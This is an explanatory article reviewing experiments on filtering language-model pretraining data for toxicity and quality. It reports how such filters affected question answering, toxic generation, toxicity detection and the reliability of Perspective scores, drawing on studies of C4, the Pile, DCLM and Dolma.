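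The benchmark's separate filter for sexual content ran before CLIP and missed some explicit captions. In a sample of about 400,000 pairs, the researchers found 211 with sexually explicit captions, all from sites that an internet company had classified as adult or violent. CLIP filtering removed all but 11 of them. If the sample is typical, the full collection of 12.8 billion pairs contained almost 7 million explicit captions before CLIP filtering.

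## What changed when the same model was trained with and without filters?

Training several models that differ only in their filters is expensive, and Albalak and colleagues noted in 2024 that few studies had measured the effects of toxicity filters. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. This was the largest public experiment of its kind at the time.

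Each model trained on about 185 billion tokens (88,064 steps, with 4,096 sequences of up to 512 tokens per step). Olmo 3's developers assembled more than 30 times as many. The results come from small models from 2023, so larger ones may respond differently.

### The filters and the tests

The researchers removed near-copies from both collections but did not apply C4's banned-word list, so their "unfiltered" C4 includes pages that the list would have removed. They scored every document with Perspective and made versions that each excluded documents scoring above one threshold (0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3), with lower thresholds being stricter. They filtered another version with the word list instead of Perspective scores.

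They also tried an *inverse* toxicity filter, which removes the least toxic documents (here those scoring below 0.06), so toxic text makes up a larger share of what remains.

To filter for quality, the researchers used a classifier that Google had built for two of its models, GLaM and PaLM. Like GPT-3's classifier, it scores a page by its words, but its examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, with no sample of pages popular on Reddit. Scores run from 0 for text most like the examples to 1 for text least like them. The researchers tried four cutoffs, removing documents that scored above 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed documents that scored below 0.5, the ones most like the good examples.

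They tested three abilities:

- **Question answering.** They trained each model further on one set of questions and answers, then tested it on nearly 30 sets drawn from Wikipedia, news, school science and other sources.
- **Toxic generation.** They gave each model the opening of a text and had it write 25 continuations. An opening counted against the model if Perspective scored any of the 25 at 0.5 or more. They also measured how often the model wrote something toxic after template sentences that mentioned a gender, race or religion. The models had no further training for this test.
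- **Toxicity identification.** They trained each model further on labelled examples from one of three collections, then tested it on other examples from the same collection. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the model rates a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%.

### Toxicity filtering

The table shows the results for C4. All figures except the text kept are average percentage changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

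| Training data | Text kept | Question answering | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse filter (below 0.06 removed) | 92% | +1.7 | +15.6 | +1.4 |
| Above 0.95 removed | 98% | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.9 removed | 95% | −0.7 | −9.0 | −0.9 |
| Above 0.7 removed | 86% | −1.2 | −23.8 | −1.6 |
| Above 0.5 removed | 76% | −2.0 | −35.0 | −1.8 |
| Above 0.3 removed | 61% | −2.7 | −52.1 | −5.2 |
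| Word list | 79% | – | −25.6 | −1.8 |

Stricter filtering made the models less likely to write toxic text, but slightly worse at recognising it and at answering questions. Toxic generation and toxicity identification also fell on the Pile, by 31.1% and 2.7% respectively at the strictest threshold.

Filtering greatly reduced toxic generation. The model trained on unfiltered C4 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 41.8% of harmless openings, compared with 19.8% after the strictest filter. If every opening carried the same risk, the chance that a single continuation was toxic would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.9%. For openings that were already toxic, the share fell from 84.6% to 55.0%, or from about 7.2% to 3.1% per continuation under the same assumption. However, Perspective scored both the training text and the model's output, so the model could have learned to avoid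 text that Perspective rates as toxic without becoming less offensive to people to the same degree.

Most of the drop in toxicity identification at the strictest threshold came from DynaHate, a collection of hateful and harmless statements written to be hard for classifiers. AUC fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on DynaHate's last round, but only from 91.1% to 90.2% on ToxiGen. The models evidently learned most of what ToxiGen required from the labelled examples, even if they had seen little abuse in pretraining.

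The word list was a less efficient filter than Perspective, which reduced toxic generation by about the same amount while removing a third less text. On C4, the list removed 21% of the text but reduced toxic generation only slightly more than a Perspective threshold of 0.7, which removed 14%. On the Pile, the list removed 29% of the text and reduced toxic generation by 28.0%, while a Perspective threshold of 0.5 removed 19% and reduced it by 26.7%. Perspective had an advantage in this comparison because it was also used to measure the toxicity of the models' output.

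Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse filters to developers who want a model that recognises toxicity, such as one for moderating comments. The inverse filter gave the best identification score in all four tests on C4, but the average improvement was only 1.4%. The model wrote more toxic text, which matters if people will also use it as a chatbot. Toxic generation rose by 15.6%, which is surprising because removing 8% of the text makes everything else only about 8.5% more common. Either the removed text had been unusually effective at reducing toxic output, or part of the increase was chance.

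### Was the cause less toxic text or just less text?

The question-answering scores fell steadily from the mildest threshold to the strictest. If filtering had no effect, five separately trained models would fall in that exact order only 1 time in 120. Stricter thresholds remove more toxic text but also more text overall, so this pattern doesn't show which caused the loss. The paper acknowledges that having less training data overall may be responsible.

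A run with a random 39% of C4 removed would have helped to settle this, but the paper doesn't report a random-removal run for any threshold. The other filters are a partial substitute because they removed similar amounts of different text.

| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7 |
| Quality, 0.975 | 91% | +2.5 |
| Toxicity, 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
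| Quality, 0.95 | 84% | +1.0 |
| Toxicity, 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Quality, 0.9 | 73% | +1.2 |
| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1 |
| Toxicity, 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Quality, 0.7 | 46% | +0.7 |

Performance depended on more than the amount of text. The model trained on the smallest version, with less than half of C4, did slightly better than the one trained on unfiltered text. The quality filter at 0.9 and the inverse quality filter each kept 73% of the text, and most of what they kept was the same. The rest was the 27% most like Wikipedia and books for the quality filter and the 27% least like them for the inverse filter, and this changed the score by 4.3 points.

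But quality filters remove the text a developer expects to be least useful, so their results may understate the harm of removing ordinary text. A model trained on a random 73% of the text would probably score between +1.2 and −3.1. If it scored about −1, the midpoint, roughly half of the 2.0% loss at a toxicity threshold of 0.5 would come from having less text. That midpoint is a guess, and the real share could be anywhere from none to all.

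"Less data" here means less variety, since every model trained for the same number of steps. Dodge and colleagues count 198 billion tokens in C4 without the word list, so training on 185 billion tokens takes a little less than one pass through it. After the strictest toxicity filter, the same training would go through the remaining text about one and a half times, repeating some pages. Developers often repeat text on purpose, as Olmo 3's did with their best pages, so a little repetition probably doesn't do much damage.

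### How much could be chance?

The researchers call their work "single shot experiments" because they couldn't afford to repeat them. Two models trained on the same text would still differ a little, and measuring that difference would require repeated runs.

The paper's appendix reports scores for unfiltered C4 twice, once beside the toxicity filters and once beside the quality filters, and the scores differ. On Social Bias Frames, one of the identification tests, the AUC is 91.2% in one place and 93.1% in the other. The rate of toxic text after the template sentences is 3.9 in one and 3.4 in the other. Averaged over all the tests, the two baselines differ by about 0.2% in identification and by 4.5% in toxic generation.

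The 52% fall in toxic generation is far too large to be chance. But a second run might not reproduce the small losses in identification at the mildest thresholds, or the question-answering scores for single subjects. For example, removing documents above 0.9 lowered the score on biomedical questions by 3.0% and raised it on common-sense questions by 2.9%, which is hard to explain by what the filter removed.

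### Quality filtering

The mildest quality filter, which removed the 9% of text least like Wikipedia and books, improved question answering the most, by 2.5%. Stricter filters gave smaller gains. Mohri and colleagues later found that even the mildest filter's benefit may disappear for larger models trained for longer. Toxicity identification hardly changed with the mildest filter but improved by 1.8% with the strictest.

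The classifier gives low scores to biomedical papers, academic writing and computer code, yet the mildest filter helped most with academic questions (+6.4%) and biomedical ones (+6.1%). These gains overlap because three sets of school science questions count towards both. Scores on questions about books fell by 2.2% with the mildest filter and 6.7% with the strictest, although books were among the classifier's examples of good text. Longpre and colleagues call this perplexing. The book score comes from a single set of questions, so the drop may not mean much.

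Quality filtering also increased toxic generation, by 7.3–11.1% depending on the threshold. This fits what Stranisci and Hardmeier later found in web text, where quality filters tended to keep flagged sentences. But the increase may be smaller, because it is only about 3–6% when measured against the paper's other scores for unfiltered C4.

The inverse quality filter also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. It is unclear why removing the best text and removing the worst would both do this. Longpre and colleagues infer that a single quality scale misses important differences between documents. A simpler possibility is that the unfiltered model happened to write less toxic text than another model trained on the same data would have.

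### Why toxic documents scored as good writing

In both C4 and the Pile, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. They were also longer, at 2.5 times the average length in C4 and 3.5 times in the Pile.

Books explain much of this in the Pile. They are its longest documents and contain the most profanity and sexual content, but their sentences are also edited, and a classifier trained on books will rate them highly. A novel with violence and sex scenes may score high for both toxicity and quality, while a page listing replacement vacuum-cleaner bags scores low for both. C4 has no separate collection of books, but stories posted on websites probably have a similar effect.

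Length may also raise the toxicity score directly, but only if Perspective scored the whole document and not just its opening.

A toxicity filter can therefore remove a lot of long, well-edited prose along with the abuse, and losing that prose may be why question answering gets worse. There is some support for this in results from the Pile, where removing books, about 7% of the text, lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7%. The strictest toxicity filter lowered it as much on C4 by removing 39% of the text. Removing the Pile's books also reduced toxic generation by 6.2%, more than removing any other source did.

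### Removing the pages that Reddit users shared

The quality classifier was not trained on examples chosen by Reddit votes, so its results are weak evidence about popularity. In the relevant test, the researchers removed OpenWebText2, the Pile's collection of pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts, and eight other kinds of source, one at a time. The last three columns again give percentage changes, this time relative to a model trained on the whole Pile.

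| Source removed | Text kept | Question answering | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs, emails and subtitles | 99% | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Wikipedia | 98% | −0.3 | +4.2 | −0.4 |
| Books | 93% | −2.7 | −6.2 | −1.3 |
| OpenWebText2 | 93% | −1.4 | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| Legal texts | 91% | −0.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Academic papers | 87% | +0.2 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Biomedical papers | 85% | −1.2 | about 0 | −0.2 |
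| Code and mathematics | 81% | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Common Crawl | 73% | −4.8 | −2.1 | −1.9 |

The pages linked from Reddit seem to have been useful for their size. Removing them hurt question answering more than removing the code and mathematics did, though code and mathematics take up almost three times as much of the Pile. The comparison slightly disadvantages code, since none of the questions required programming.

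The loss of 1.4% is also less certain than it looks, because the model trained on the whole Pile probably scored high by chance on questions drawn from the web. All nine removals lowered the score on those questions by at least 2.5%. Removing the chat logs, emails and subtitles appeared to lower it by 3.7%, but they are barely 1% of the text and can hardly matter that much. Removing OpenWebText2 lowered it by 4.1%, which is the average for the nine removals.

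The toxicity result may also partly reflect overlap between the test and the training data. The openings in RealToxicityPrompts come from OpenWebText, an earlier collection of the same kind as OpenWebText2. A model trained without OpenWebText2 would have been trained on fewer of those pages, and might write fewer toxic continuations partly because the originals were missing from its training data. On the template sentences, which don't have this problem, the rate fell only from 4.6 to 4.3, well within the margin of error.

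The experiment also didn't remove all of Reddit's influence. The Pile's Common Crawl pages remained, and the Pile's developers had chosen those partly because they resembled OpenWebText2. The test shows roughly what a model loses without one collection of popular pages, but not what happens when a developer uses popularity to filter everything else.

### Earlier and later experiments

No published study seems to have repeated the whole experiment, but several tested parts of it. Ngo and colleagues had already found in 2021 that models trained on text filtered with their trigger phrases wrote less toxic text but did slightly worse on standard tests of predicting text. They partly explained the lower scores by pointing out that one of the tests, made from news articles, contains words from common banned-word lists. A model that has learned to avoid those words will predict that text less well,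 even if it is no less capable. This effect probably matters less for question answering, where few answers are likely to be obscene.

The closest later test, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), added toxic text instead of removing it. The researchers trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the training data, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers trained two models for each mixture, which gave them some check on chance variation.

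Toxicity detection on ToxiGen improved as the share of 4chan rose, in line with the 2023 result. The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell toxic from harmless text using only the model's internal activity. The probes were on average around one percentage point more accurate on a model trained with 25% 4chan than on one trained with none, a small difference but very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0002). The models trained on more 4chan also wrote more toxic text, although the paper's main argument is that post-training can then remove the toxicity more easily.

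Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant, so a shortage of clean text can't explain their results. But total training text rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with the most toxic text also had the most text. The extra text could have contributed to the higher scores that models trained with a moderate amount of 4chan got on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Small gains on MMLU are also weak evidence, because models this small usually score close to guessing. Training another set of models with an equal amount of harmless forum posts in place of 4chan would have separated the effect of toxicity from the effect of more text.

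Soldaini and colleagues, who developed Dolma, got the opposite result for general ability. Their test models did better with toxicity filtering than without it, and generally best with the stricter threshold. The models had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on up to 150 billion tokens, about the same scale as in the 2023 study.

The results may disagree for several reasons. Dolma's filter deletes individual sentences, whereas Longpre and colleagues removed whole documents. Dolma's developers also had trillions of tokens of web text, so their test models probably didn't have to repeat any text after filtering. If so, the contrast suggests that some of the loss in the 2023 experiment came from the smaller and less varied collections that filtering left behind.

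The tests differed too. The Dolma paper tested models on eight standard tasks without further training, and gave the most detail on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Common-sense questions were also where mild toxicity filtering helped in the 2023 tests, with gains of 1.7% and 2.9% at the two highest thresholds. None of Dolma's eight tasks measures how well a model recognises toxic text, so its results don't contradict the finding that filtering makes a model worse at this.

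## Does selecting popular text still help at larger scale?

In the 2023 experiments, which used models with 1.5 billion parameters, the mildest quality filter helped most. Later work on larger models found clear gains from much stricter selection, provided the developer had far more web text than the model could train on. The gains shrink and can reverse when text is so scarce that the model has to train on the same text many times.

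### The case for selection

DCLM fixes the model and training procedure, so differences in results come from the training text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare classifiers trained on different examples of good text. Each classifier chose pages from the same pool of cleaned web text, and the researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens of each selection. The main score averages 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect.

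| Good examples | Share of pages kept | Main score (22 tasks) | All 53 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 answers and instruction data | 10% | 41.0 | 21.4 | 29.2% |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 | 21.5 | 27.2% |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 | 20.3 | 24.2% |
| GPT-3-style mixture | 10% | 37.5 | 20.0 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 19.1 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 18.7 | 25.0% |

Highly voted ELI5 answers combined with instruction data beat the GPT-3-style mixture by 3.5 points and Wikipedia by 5.3. The MMLU scores are less informative because random guessing scores 25%, but the advantage grew with more training. A model of about the same size reached 64% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM's selection. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much compute.

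This is good evidence that selecting text helps, but weaker evidence for selecting it by popularity. OpenWebText2 was also selected using Reddit votes, and it did worst. It scored 34.7, while RefinedWeb, which was made without a quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale. The 41.0 also came from a mixture, so it doesn't show how much the voted answers contributed.

It may not have mattered much that people had voted on the answers in DCLM's mixture. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, selected web pages by their similarity to several collections and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. Selecting pages similar to DCLM's mixture gave an average of 60.2% on ten tests, compared with 56.0% for no selection. Selecting pages similar to a set of mathematics exercises, which nobody had voted on, gave 60.4%.

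Human judgement was no better a guide to which filter would produce the best model. Li and colleagues had 16 AI students and professors mark 499 web pages as good or bad training text. The filter that agreed with them most, which asked a language model whether a page was useful, produced a worse model than several simple classifiers that agreed with them less. Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose too narrow a range of text.

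### What the benchmarks leave out

According to the Apple paper, every selection method has a target, even if nobody states one. DCLM's developers tried various examples of good text and kept those that raised benchmark scores, so which pages counted as good depended partly on the benchmarks.

The gain came entirely from exam-style questions. When the Apple researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, DCLM's classifier raised the average score over ten tests from 63.3% to 64.8%. Scores rose by 8.5 points on MMLU and by 1.4 to 3.6 points on three sets of science questions. Scores on the other six tests, which cover common sense, trivia and the prediction of missing words, fell by 0.2 points on average. Exam-style questions resemble the explanations and instructions that the classifier was trained to select.

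Selecting text for one kind of test can make a model worse at another. In a smaller version of the experiment, a model trained on pages resembling MMLU questions scored 53.0% on MMLU and 59.2% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. A model trained on pages resembling LAMBADA scored 26.2% and 75.5%. Even a model trained on pages selected for all ten tests scored lower on 39 other tests than one trained on DCLM's selection (44.2 versus 46.3).

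If two standard benchmarks can diverge this much, a gain on both is weak evidence about anything neither covers. DCLM's 53 tasks include trivia, arithmetic, reading comprehension and law-school admission questions, but no test of dialect. A model could get worse at understanding AAE, or better, since a more capable model may cope better with every kind of English, and its score wouldn't show which had happened. Nor would the score show whether the model had got better or worse on a topic such as home inspection.

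Li and colleagues name fairness, safety and languages other than English as areas for further work, but they did compare their final model with three others on toxicity. It wrote toxic text slightly less often than the others but was the worst at identifying toxic comments, with 53% correct compared with 56–74% for the others. The four models differed in much more than their filters, so the comparison doesn't show that DCLM's selection caused these results.

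### A proxy pushed too far

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* found in 2021 that stricter selection could make a model worse. It used a classifier like the Pile's, trained to recognise pages similar to OpenWebText2, and discarded between 41% and 93% of Common Crawl documents. Stricter filters drew on more of the crawl so that every training set contained 40 gigabytes of text, which means a shortage of text can't explain the results.

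In one experiment, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first as the filter became stricter, then fell. On almost every task, a less heavily filtered model did best. The models had only 1.3 billion parameters, and some of their scores stayed close to chance. But GPT-3's filter discarded about 98.7% of its documents, more than any filter in the experiment.

The paper explains the fall by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking its target once people optimize for the measure. The classifier's score partly reflects good writing and partly a superficial resemblance to pages that Reddit users linked to, so a stricter threshold selects more strongly for both. If the two were unrelated, average quality could keep rising, only more slowly than the score. For performance to fall, selecting for the resemblance must also do harm, and one likely harm is a loss of variety in the text.

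To test this, the paper measured how much of each training set resembled books. The share of book-like documents should have risen if the filter favoured good writing in general, but it stayed about level until the filter was discarding roughly 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Scores on LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, began to fall somewhat later. Text resembling medical abstracts showed a similar pattern. The classifier was evidently discarding useful kinds of writing that Reddit users seldom linked to.

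In DCLM's experiments, by contrast, the strictest threshold gave the best main score. The two results are compatible because DCLM used a different classifier, and OpenWebText2 was the worst of the example sets it tried for training one. As the threshold tightens, a poor proxy for quality presumably does damage sooner than a good one. The more recent *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that classifier-based filtering improved scores on some benchmarks without consistently making models better at predicting the high-quality text the classifier had learned from.

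### Training on everything

In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues instead asked how well a model can do with a given collection and unlimited compute. They trained models of many sizes for many lengths of time and compared the lowest loss reached with each collection. This favours large collections, since a model runs out of new text to learn from sooner in a small one.

They drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

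| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages that don't repeat themselves much | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb rules | Pages that pass the three filters above and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
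| DCLM | The best-scoring RefinedWeb pages, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

The unfiltered pool was the worst of the six collections to train on with little compute, but the best with the most compute. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did as well when trained on the pool as when trained on the four milder selections, even after 100 billion tokens. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the pool than with any filtered selection if they were trained for long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner.

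The researchers measured loss on samples of C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of machine-written educational texts, all much cleaner than the training pool. A model trained on the whole pool, including spam and pages in other languages, became better at predicting clean English text than a model trained only on such text. This is more surprising than the same result would be on raw web pages. Three benchmarks showed roughly the same trends, with much more noise.

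Fourteen million tokens may be far too few to test DCLM's selection fairly on a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave that model 100 million tokens chosen by DCLM's method, about seven times its proper share, but the model trained on the unfiltered pool still performed better.

### Shuffled words and random strings

The researchers also deliberately added junk text. In one test, they made up 10,000 "words" from random letters and strung them together into documents. In another, they took web pages that weren't in the pool and shuffled their words, adding as much as eight times the amount of real text.

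Small models did worse with either kind of junk, but the gap narrowed as models grew. At 330 million parameters, most of the models trained on shuffled text overtook the one trained on the plain pool after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception was the model trained on the most shuffled text, which was still improving when training stopped. Shuffled pages keep some information, since a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together.

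The one drawback of the shuffled text was that models trained on it were worse at predicting the first word of a document, because nothing before that word indicates whether the document is shuffled. A few words later, a large model can detect the shuffling and adjust its predictions.

The paper offers a simple mathematical model of why size matters. Text comes from several unrelated sources, and a model has room to learn *r* patterns. Its lowest possible error is

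Σ σ*ⱼ*² + noise

where σ*ⱼ*² is the error that learning pattern *j* would remove, and the sum covers the patterns left over after the model has learned the *r* most valuable. Suppose junk contains one pattern worth 9, and useful text contains two worth 4 and 1. A model with room for two patterns learns the junk and the larger useful pattern but misses the other, so a filter that removed the junk would help it. A model with room for three learns everything, and the filter gains it nothing.

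### When bad text does harm

Junk that a model can recognise as junk is different from text that looks reliable but is false. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France would teach a model the wrong answer, whatever its size. They derive a formula for how much a filter helps in such a case:

gain = −ln[*p* + (1 − *p*)*k*]

Here *p* is the share of the relevant text that gives the right answer, and *k* is the fraction of wrong text the filter keeps divided by the fraction of right text it keeps. If 90% of the text is right and the filter keeps 10% of the right text and 5% of the wrong text, then *k* is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.05. If the filter instead keeps 2% of the right text and 4% of the wrong text, *k* is 2 and the loss rises by 0.10.

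To see how common false text is, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge them. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages refuting it by at least 12 to 1 in each of four subjects. At 12 to 1, even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only about 0.08. The subjects, which included astronomy and world religions, are probably easier than contested questions such as whether a vaccine is safe.

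This analysis doesn't apply to abuse, because an insult is not a wrong answer to a question. Measuring loss on educational text also doesn't penalise a model for predicting insults accurately. None of the five filters scored text for toxicity, and the paper didn't measure how often the models wrote toxic text, so its results don't show that leaving out a toxicity filter would be safe.

The paper also didn't test dialect. C4 and FineWeb-Edu contain almost no AAE, so a model could get much better at AAE with hardly any change in the reported loss. An unfiltered pool contains at least as much AAE as any selection from it, but it is unknown whether that made the models better at AAE.

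### From 670 million tokens to 240 trillion

Developers train large models on far more than 670 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with pools of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. At these sizes, they compared the unfiltered pool only with one filtered by the RefinedWeb rules and did not test DCLM's much stricter selection.

Larger pools made it harder for models trained on unfiltered text to beat the best RefinedWeb model. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the smallest pool, about three through a pool of 2 billion tokens, and about ten through one of 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model never beat the RefinedWeb model with the largest pool. Larger models needed fewer passes, so the researchers could estimate the model size and training length a given pool would require.

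They extended the trend to DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the pool. Both estimates came to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The paper puts the largest pretraining runs at around 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 2,000 times less, and cites a forecast that they will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because they imply very different models, neither of which resembles anything in the experiments. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. At 10³⁰ operations, the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the pool, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters and four passes. The tested pools also differed in size by a factor of only 15, and the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the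 largest of them.

Some differences between the experiments and real training could move the estimate in either direction. A small random sample has a much lower share of duplicates than the full crawl. The models were all dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token, and the paper notes that other designs may be less stable. The pool also predates 2023, so it contains little AI-written text.

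The Apple researchers found a similar trend without any repetition. The best share of text to keep rose from the top 3% at 10²⁰ operations to a projected 30% at 10²³. They summarise it as

best percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25

where *C* is the number of operations. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵, far below Mohri and colleagues' estimate. But "100%" here means keeping all of a collection that its developers had already cleaned and expanded with machine-rewritten text, not a raw crawl. The researchers also warn that the curve may bend at larger scales, and they found a much slower shift when they kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer. The direction of the trend is better established than the point at which filtering stops helping.

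### If text runs short

Strict filters can leave too little text for a large model. DCLM's selection contains 3.8 trillion tokens, so a developer who wanted to train on 23.8 trillion, as Reflection did for Beam, would have to go through it more than six times. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues expect the limited size of heavily filtered collections to become a practical constraint as compute grows. According to Mohri and colleagues, Fang and colleagues also found that repeating good text can still work better than using less strictly filtered text when compute is limited.

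*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) states that data has already replaced compute as the bottleneck. It finds that repeating data beyond a certain point makes a model worse, and that past that point compute is better used on a larger model.

Two other papers from 2026 compared repetition with looser filtering. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, models trained on the top 1% of pages by quality score had a loss of 2.80 by 30 billion tokens, because they had repeated so much text. Models trained on the next 9% reached 2.33, which means they gave the correct next token about 1.6 times as much probability, on average.

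No one seems to have repeated Mohri and colleagues' whole experiment, but Jha, Li and colleagues tested a closely related question in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026). They mixed DCLM's filtered text with its raw pool in five proportions. When every model repeated its text equally often, a higher proportion of filtered text was always better. But one pass through raw text beat 32 passes through filtered text. The researchers expect an intermediate level of filtering to do best.

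They mainly studied mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and now dominate large-scale training. In their tests, performance began to decline after four repetitions of the data for these models, compared with about eight for dense models. Data scarcity may therefore affect current designs sooner than Mohri and colleagues' results with dense models suggest. However, the filtering comparison used very small models, with 80 million active parameters. Heavy dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, also made repetition much less harmful.

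If text, rather than compute, does become the limit on training, the performance argument for excluding unpopular pages weakens. A developer with spare compute would gain more from new pages than from training on the same explanations a tenth time. But lowering the filter's threshold adds pages in order of score, starting with those that just missed it. The pages least like the classifier's examples, such as a home inspector's or a quilter's, would be added last.

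Developers can also generate more text from the pages they already prefer. Nemotron-CC, the collection behind the Apple formula, includes 1.9 trillion tokens that a language model produced by rewriting web pages. The model rewrote the highest-scoring pages in five styles and the lowest-scoring pages only once. Developers who respond to a shortage of text this way could increase the influence of the pages they favour.

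## Is the measured drop in toxicity real, and are excluded groups served worse?

Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter C4 and to score the models' output, so the drop they measured in toxic generation may be partly an artefact. Checking this requires scoring the output a second way, preferably with human raters.

### One tool as filter and judge

Suppose an unfiltered model writes 1,000 passages, 60 of them toxic. Perspective flags the 30 that contain swearing and misses the other 30, which are hateful but polite. It also wrongly flags 20 harmless passages that mention gay people, for a total of 50. A developer then filters the training data with Perspective and trains a new model. Its 1,000 passages include 6 that are abusive and contain swearing, 30 that are hateful but polite, and 5 harmless ones that Perspective wrongly flags. Perspective now flags 11 passages, a fall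 of 78%, while the number of toxic passages has fallen from 60 to 36, or 40%. Part of the measured drop comes from the loss of harmless passages that mention gay people.

These numbers are invented, but Perspective makes both kinds of error. In the tests described earlier, it missed three-quarters of ToxiGen's hateful statements and gave higher toxicity scores to sentences containing "gay".

Researchers often use Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate models. Among the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 61 used it for evaluation, about twice as many as used it to filter pretraining data. They argue that using it for both hides its mistakes, because a model that has learned those mistakes gets a good score for it. Switching to another classifier may not help, since Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was also trained on Jigsaw's rated comments.

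Perspective's scores also change over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the saved output of 37 models from HELM, a public benchmark. The toxicity figures changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd on the same output. Models scored at the same time are still comparable, but a new model may look less toxic than one with an older published score only because Perspective now gives the same text lower scores.

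### What human raters found

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) compared Perspective's toxicity scores with people's judgments. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and others on versions of C4 that excluded documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They measured toxic generation as Longpre and colleagues later did, so the middle columns of the table give the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

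| Training data | Documents kept | Harmless openings | Toxic openings | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Above 0.2 removed | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Above 0.1 removed | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Above 0.05 removed | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

These thresholds are far stricter than those in the 2023 experiment, but this version of C4 had already been filtered with the banned-word list. Only 0.6% of its documents scored 0.5 or more. The results therefore show the additional effect of Perspective after that earlier filtering.

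The researchers then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per method. They included extra continuations with high Perspective scores, to have enough to study, and corrected for this in the averages. Average human ratings largely fell as Perspective's scores did, so people also found the filtered models less toxic. The sample included low-scoring text too, so the raters could catch abuse that Perspective had missed.

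This check wasn't fully independent of Perspective, since the raters followed a lightly adapted version of its instructions. The raters also often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

High Perspective scores became much less reliable after filtering. People judged far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and after the strongest measures most were false positives. A model trained on the most strictly filtered version of C4, with a second filter on its output, wrote an advertisement for double-bass lessons that scored 0.95. Among continuations scoring above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's and 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's.

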